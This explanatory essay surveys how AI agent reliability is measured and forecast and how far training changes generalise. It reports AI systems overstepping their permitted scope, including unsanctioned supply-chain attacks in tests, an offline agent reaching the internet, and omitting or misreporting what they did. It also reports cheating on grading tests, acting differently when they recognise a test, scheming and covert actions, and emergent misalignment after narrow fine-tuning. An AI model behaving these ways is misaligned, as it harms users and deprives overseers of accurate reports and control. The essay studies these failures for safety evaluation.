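The simplest way to use agreement is to accept an answer only when three runs give the same one. This raised accuracy for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama from 74–82% to about 88%, but the agents then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs, which leaves no question unanswered, added at most two points.

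Voting helped so little because many mistakes were the same on every run. Each model was consistent but wrong on between 5.5% and 10% of the questions. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Agent A has the same problem if it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt at one of its two hard tasks. Those failures are easy to anticipate once its answers have been checked, but repetition alone will never reveal them. Mehta's automatic marking also rejected some correct answers because they were written in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". These made up about 30% of the consistent answers to hard questions that were marked wrong.

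Unlike Rabanser and colleagues, Mehta set his agents' temperature to 0.7, so some of the variation between runs was deliberate. The two most accurate models in his study were also the two most consistent, which suggests that accuracy and consistency can improve together, although four models are too few to establish a trend. Comparisons based on single runs ranked the models wrongly 29% of the time.

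*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a smaller test of agents under conditions like those of commercial use, also found that wording matters. It gave agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o a set of 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% on requests that included synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and corrections made partway through. This is a harder test than rewording alone, because a correction changes what the agent has to keep track of.

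The fall amounts to 14 more failures in 160 attempts, which covered only 20 tasks. Gupta also compared a simple agent design with one that reflects on its failures before trying again. The simple design recovered from 81% of the faults it encountered, against 67% for the reflective one. The designs encountered 47 and 52 faults respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both models are also old by now. The test is weak evidence that rewording still causes trouble, and it provides little information about current models.

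### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make it unnecessary to measure reliability separately. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. However, they consider this argument of little practical use because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect agents to keep falling short, since researchers design harder tests as models improve.

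Under the consistency formula, the lowest possible value rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A high enough accuracy therefore guarantees consistency on any fixed set of tasks. It does not guarantee discrimination, because even at 99% accuracy, confidence may be as high on the failures as on the successes. It also does not guarantee that performance will hold when the wording changes, or that the failures will be harmless.

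How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it manages a database on its own. They also grant that people don't always want consistency. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas two days in a row would probably like two different lists.

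Their evidence has several limits, most of which they state themselves. The study covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) for each. Other scaffolds might produce quite different results. The language model that judged rule violations can make mistakes. The study set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and different weights would give a different trend. The uneven results on the individual measures are therefore more informative than the small overall gain.

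### What a time horizon leaves out

The time horizon, a popular measure of capability, also depends on the success rate chosen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It also estimates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models tend to do better on shorter tasks.

The relationship between the two depends on how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. A common way to describe the decline is the logistic curve

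p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets the steepness. The 80% horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/b). Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours. If b is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes and its 99% horizon is only 73 seconds. If b is 2, the same model has an 80% horizon of an hour and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes.

If h doubles and b stays the same, every horizon doubles, so the model can do tasks twice as long at any given success rate. But the ratios between horizons don't change. When b is 1, the 99% horizon is still about a hundred times shorter than the 50% horizon. Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons over time would show whether success is starting to decline more steeply with task length. Estimates of the 99% horizon are much less certain, because they depend on the curve having the right shape at its far end,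 where a few faulty tasks can change the result.

Neither horizon measures consistency. An 80% success rate on half-hour tasks could come from an agent like A, which always solves the same four-fifths of them, or from an agent like B, which has an 80% chance on each. Telling the two apart requires running each task repeatedly and calculating its success rate separately.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

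In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more capable and, in some respects, less dependable. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in the company's own tests the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back with the user. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

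Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was nevertheless better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that tries another route when the first one fails will complete more tasks, but the other route may be one that nobody authorised. A score that counts only completed tasks gives equal credit for authorised and unauthorised routes.

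Results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much a finding about scope can depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model would exceed its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued even after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of scope.

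The two results are compatible. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour. Completing such an attack also takes skill, not just willingness, so the weaker model may have tried more often than it succeeded. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's evaluation would have expected the newer model to stay within its limits better than the older one. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

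OpenAI also paused training and tool use for its most capable models in September, after an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent ran on a different model, so the incident is not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

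On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so tests may be a poorer guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

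## Predicting behaviour from outputs alone

Engineers can try to predict a neural network's behaviour from a record of its inputs and outputs, without examining its internals. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing anything about their brains. It needs only records of past drivers and a few facts about its customers, such as age and mileage.

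Anyone with access to a model can build such a record, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Predicting whether a network will succeed at a task is also easier than doing the task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the task from the problem of predicting whether the result will be valid, meaning correct, safe or good by some other measure. Someone who doesn't speak Polish may still know that a translation app fails on Polish sentences with two negatives.

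### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

Large training runs are extremely expensive, so developers train small models first and extrapolate from them. They rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss (the average error in predicting the next piece of text), C is the amount of computation, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The constants come from fitting the formula to small models. On a graph with logarithmic axes, L − E falls in a straight line as C grows, and the developer extends that line. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the loss above E.

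*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes scaling laws for pre-training loss as well established. Success on a specific ("downstream") task is much harder to forecast. The loss averages over an enormous number of small predictions, so their individual quirks largely cancel out, and it falls a little whenever the model improves a little. A task may depend on a tiny share of those predictions, and an answer usually counts as either right or wrong. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few (inverse scaling).

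### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did little better than chance, while larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent. If the small models' scores show no trend, researchers cannot extrapolate from them to predict how well larger models will do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but measuring accuracy per digit would show steady progress.

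This explains only some cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later literature, concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. A smoother metric is also less helpful if the user needs the whole answer to be right. If a developer forecasts p as 0.93 and it turns out to be 0.90, the error is small, but the developer will predict that 48% of complete answers are right when the actual figure is 35%.

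### Task forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now forecast a task score from the loss instead of directly from the amount of computation. In the best case the relationship is

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) followed this kind of curve closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

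Seemingly minor choices also changed the results. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better for CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Scores on another test, CommonsenseQA, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A third test showed no trend in one study only because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore be predictable with better measurement. Lourie and colleagues, whose data come from only two projects, allow for this by describing scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice".

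*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pre-training loss have matching capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into pieces. A developer who changes the data for the next model can't rely on this match. Further training can also break the link between loss and capabilities, as it did in Yang and Park's artificial world of cities.

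*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network, rather than fitting a fixed formula, to predict task scores. The network uses the losses on individual pieces of text, which an average would hide. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better on average than the usual S-shaped scaling curves. This is a relative gain, so the errors could still be large on some tasks. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's average score, a user would not know which questions the model will get wrong.

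### A second system that forecasts the first

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes using a separate model, called an assessor, to forecast an AI system's individual results. The assessor learns from a record of where the system succeeded and failed. It can then estimate the system's chance of success on a new input before anyone runs the system on it.

The framework defines unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any available forecaster can achieve:

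Q = min over g in G of E[S(g(i, s, u), v)]

Here g is a forecaster, G is the set of forecasters that someone has the resources to build, i is the input, s is the system, u is the user and v is the actual outcome. S is a penalty for a bad forecast, such as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Unpredictability therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the system, and a better formula may easily predict a pattern that a simple one misses. But randomness in the system limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If a system succeeds at random on 70% of its runs, the best possible forecast is always 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.21.

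Six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%, illustrate the definition. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two more depend on both in a way that a simple formula can capture, while the last two follow no such formula. A passenger would have good reason to prefer one of the first two. The company could let the car drive only within its validity envelope, the framework's term for the conditions under which the forecaster expects the car to do well enough.

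In a competition for agents that navigate a simulated world, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable.

The framework's most practical example is a 2022 experiment in which four versions of GPT-3 converted messy data into a standard format. The assessor was a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees whose results are averaged. It estimated the chance of success from features of each input and facts about the model, such as its size. Rejecting every input with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69.2% on the remaining inputs, compared with 55.2% on all inputs. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor, but obtaining it meant running GPT-3 on every input.

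### Scales of demand and ability

An assessor can easily learn quirks of its training questions that don't carry over to new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ADeLe, meant to avoid this by rating every question on the abilities it demands. ADeLe has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for it might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

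GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Unlike a benchmark score, this doesn't depend directly on how many easy questions the test contains.

In the version that *Nature* published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use these profiles to explain some puzzling results. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although the designers of both tests claimed to measure mathematical reasoning. The model's ability was about 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while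 hard OlymMATH questions require level 4 or 5 on some scales.

To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 language models, using the 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these with a fine-tuned Llama model that read the full question, and with a random forest that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the words. The table gives each assessor's discrimination, with its calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

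| Source of the new questions | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

A forecaster who knew only a model's average score would do no better than chance at telling which questions the model would answer correctly (a discrimination of 0.5). On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions based on the demand levels gave a success a higher probability than a failure three times out of four, and the probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. These predictions are good enough to estimate how a model will do on a batch of new questions, or to send a question to whichever model is more likely to answer it correctly, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any single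 answer.

The more accurate models were not always more predictable. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of all questions correctly, and GPT-4o 71%. But when the assessor moved from familiar questions to unfamiliar benchmarks, its discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, and only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. They expect the assessor's accuracy on new benchmarks to approach its accuracy on familiar ones if the training questions cover more combinations of demands, but they have not shown this.

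Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are discrimination scores of 0.88 and 0.87, which do not measure accuracy and apply to new questions from familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the scores were 0.83 and 0.82.

All 15 models are now old, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the method. The published forecasts also concern correct answers, and a forecast that a model can answer a question is little evidence of whether it will, for example, exceed its instructions. Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for safety or for a model's tendencies.

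Knowing the general subject of a task is not enough to predict how well a model will do it. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested language models that estimate probabilities about individual cases, and found that their performance varied widely between tasks that used the same dataset. A model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey might predict their health badly from the same survey. Good performance on tasks with known answers often did not carry over to a task whose answers were unknown.

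### What a clean test record can rule out

Some failures are so rare or so harmful that developers hope never to see one in testing. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and passes n independent tests without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 and

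p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on a system's failure rate after n tests without a failure. After 3,000 such tests, the failure rate may still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure.

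The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 30 requests, each worded in 100 slightly different ways. If the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the developer has only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats every pass alike, although some passes are much closer to failure than others. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score

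ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The riskiest of n prompts should score about as high as the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast of

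ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose one prompt in a hundred has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in a thousand has at least a 1% chance. A test set of a thousand prompts may well contain no failures, but these figures can still be used to forecast the risk in larger sets. Let p be the riskiest prompt's chance of producing the behaviour. From a hundred prompts to a thousand, −log p shrinks by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, p will be about 5% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

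To test the forecasts, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. From small test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests would be. They tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to save computation.

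The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the highest scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers.

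Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a request would have a high chance of revealing a key piece of information, using a test set in which no request did. Those forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average. In a more realistic but smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a success if it contained the key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

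The same method worked on prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For the riskiest system prompt, the forecast probability of the bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no system prompt in the test set had raised that probability above one half. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's quiz answers may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

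A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

### When the sample is not representative

All these methods assume that future inputs will resemble the ones already sampled or differ from them in a known way. Scaling laws also make the same assumption about how the next model is trained and tested.

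Evaluators can sometimes adjust for a known difference between the test cases and the cases in actual use. Suppose a medical model fails on 1% of younger patients and 5% of older ones, and a tenth of the test patients were older. Its failure rate in testing was then 1.4%. A hospital where 30% of patients are older can expect a rate of 2.2%, provided the rate within each group stays the same. The hospital couldn't have made this correction if the tests had included no older patients.

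Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "future" prompts from the same source, and say they did not study shifts between the two. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports success at modelling the risk of unseen prompts, using 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. It split the prompts at random, so paraphrases of one request could appear in both the test set and the unseen set. There were also only about twice as many unseen prompts as test prompts.

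Results on real conversations are less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

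Those prompts were split at random too, so a shift between testing and use was not the cause. The line also has to stay straight far beyond the highest test scores, and the test set has to include the kinds of prompt that will prove most dangerous. A random sample can easily miss a rare kind, and the line then describes only the ordinary prompts. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's artificial experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. About 87% of random test sets of 44 prompts would contain no such attack, but about 94% of sets of 891 would contain at least one.

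The squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the later prompts came from the other kinds.

Better statistics cannot solve this in general. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the scores on rare ones. They propose changing the model by fine-tuning it until the line fits its highest scores. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, the training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare dangerous kinds, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

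Attackers can deliberately make a test sample out of date. A prompt that appears once in a billion ordinary conversations can become common within a day of someone posting it online. Tests from the previous week that found no failures then give no useful bound on the failure rate.

Some models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, also show signs of recognising tests, and may respond to the test itself. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the developer's records will contain few failures or near misses, and an assessor trained on those records will forecast good behaviour in ordinary use too. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the assessor's forecasts more confident but no more accurate.

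## What training and steering change, and how far the change carries

Developers forecast a model's behaviour and also change it, either by training the model further or by altering its activations while it runs. They measure the change on one set of tasks and then rely on it for others.

### What the training signal leaves free

Fine-tuning on examples makes a set of chosen answers more likely. It lowers the loss

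L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log P_θ(y_i | x_i)

where x_i is a prompt, y_i is the answer the developer wants, and P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. Only the n training prompts appear in the formula, so it leaves the answers to all other prompts underspecified.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training raises the average reward. The grader may give the same reward to very different answers, so this training also leaves some of the model's behavior undetermined. For example, if the grader checks only whether a program passes a set of tests, a program that solves the problem and one that cheats the tests earn the same reward.

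Training on one prompt also affects others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a very simple model represents each prompt as a pair of numbers h and computes its output as w·h, where w holds the weights. A training step on the prompt h = (1, 0) adds (1, 0) to w, which raises that prompt's output by 1. The output for a second prompt, (0.6, 0.8), then rises by 0.6, and the output for a third, (0, 1), doesn't change. The change carries over in proportion to the overlap between the prompts' representations. In a deep network, it depends on the overlap between gradients, which shifts as training goes on, so it is hard to tell from the training examples alone how far a change will carry.

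### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on one narrow task changed its answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or malicious). The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

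Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

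The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Fine-tuning on bad examples might pass on malicious tendencies from the model that wrote them. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about such tendencies.

Training data can cause emergent misalignment without being harmful. Woodruff found this effect with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) later used a dataset of such tastes.

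The rates vary widely. Turner and colleagues, whose results Wang and colleagues summarise, designed new datasets of harmful advice to make the effect as strong and clear as possible. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a much weaker effect in six small models that were also trained on ordinary chat data.

| Model | Narrow training data | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% | Betley and colleagues |
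| A model with 14 billion parameters | Harmful advice | Up to 40% | Turner and colleagues |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice | 4.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Risky financial advice, plus chat data | 18% (± 8) | *Activation Oracles* |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, five other versions | Harmful advice, plus chat data | Negligible | *Activation Oracles* |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different graders and sometimes different questions. But they do show that narrow training on bad data does not always make a model broadly malicious.

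### A villain's voice, or ordinary generalisation?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations using a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They found the features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, then added each one to the original model's activations to see its effect.

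The most powerful feature, labeled "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

On their account, a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Strengthening the villain's pattern makes flawed code or bad advice more likely, which reduces the training loss. The same pattern then affects answers on every other subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web documents most closely connected with these features included many stories about villains and domination.

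Li and colleagues think this explanation relies too much on the idea of a character. They collected 822 varied prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the average for the training prompts. Another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

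Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The misalignment is therefore broad but uneven, as we would expect from the simple model above. They also found that activations from before the fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be after it.

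The correlation of −0.73 is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself lead to harmful answers. The automatic scores correlated only 0.6 with human scores.

To test the persona account, Li and colleagues instructed models that had not had the harmful fine-tuning to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm almost disappeared on average, at −0.08, but it was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a general evil persona, though the split between models makes the contrast with fine-tuning less clear.

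Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single villain persona shared by the misaligned models. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, with the same content, reduced misalignment by about half on average. They also took two versions of Olmo, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code, and extracted from each the direction in its activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. The two directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical version's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version instead raised the rate to 15.3%, so a repair designed for one misaligned model can make another worse.

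The two accounts may be partly compatible. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different combinations of features, and that the combination for insecure code was the most distinctive. Neither account fully explains why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code without changing its other behavior, which the training loss would allow. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a solution by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

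### Does the misalignment go away?

Wang and colleagues quickly reversed the broad misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. Training it on just over a hundred examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the model trained on that advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

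Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, suggest that some quick recoveries have a more trivial cause, the length of the training answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of bad advice didn't make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice did bring back the misalignment. OpenAI's result may not have the same cause, since the data were different.

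Whether misalignment is detected also depends on the test. Rao and colleagues saw little sign of it on StrongReject, a standard test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, because the fine-tuning mainly affected answers to harmless ones. Wang and colleagues trained another model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. When they mixed bad examples into good data, 5% was enough to make the toxic-persona feature more active, while the misalignment score was still zero.

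Small changes to the wording can alter a test result. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of each of the eight standard questions. The average harmfulness score for the same question varied by roughly 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the model. A direction they fitted to the activations predicted these changes with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, while distance from the training data did not predict them. For paraphrased questions, the direction's correlations were only 0.33 to 0.42.

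### Training against covert actions

Developers also train models to behave better, and here too they need to know how far the improvement carries. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a large experiment of this kind, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that the user needs, so they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such actions before doing anything else.

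The 26 test evaluations covered more than 180 environments and differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction on new tasks is strong evidence that the models learned more than how to handle particular examples. The training did not eliminate covert actions, and some of the remaining failures were serious.

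The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and its absence made them more common. Some of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

The size of the problem depends on figures that are difficult to obtain. If a model recognises a share q of its tests, the measured rate of covert actions is

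measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

where a is the rate when it recognises a test and b is the rate when it does not. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 4% of the others. The measured rate is 0.4%. In ordinary use, if the model never believes that it is being tested, the rate is 4%. A measured rate of 0.4% is equally consistent with a model that behaves identically in both situations.

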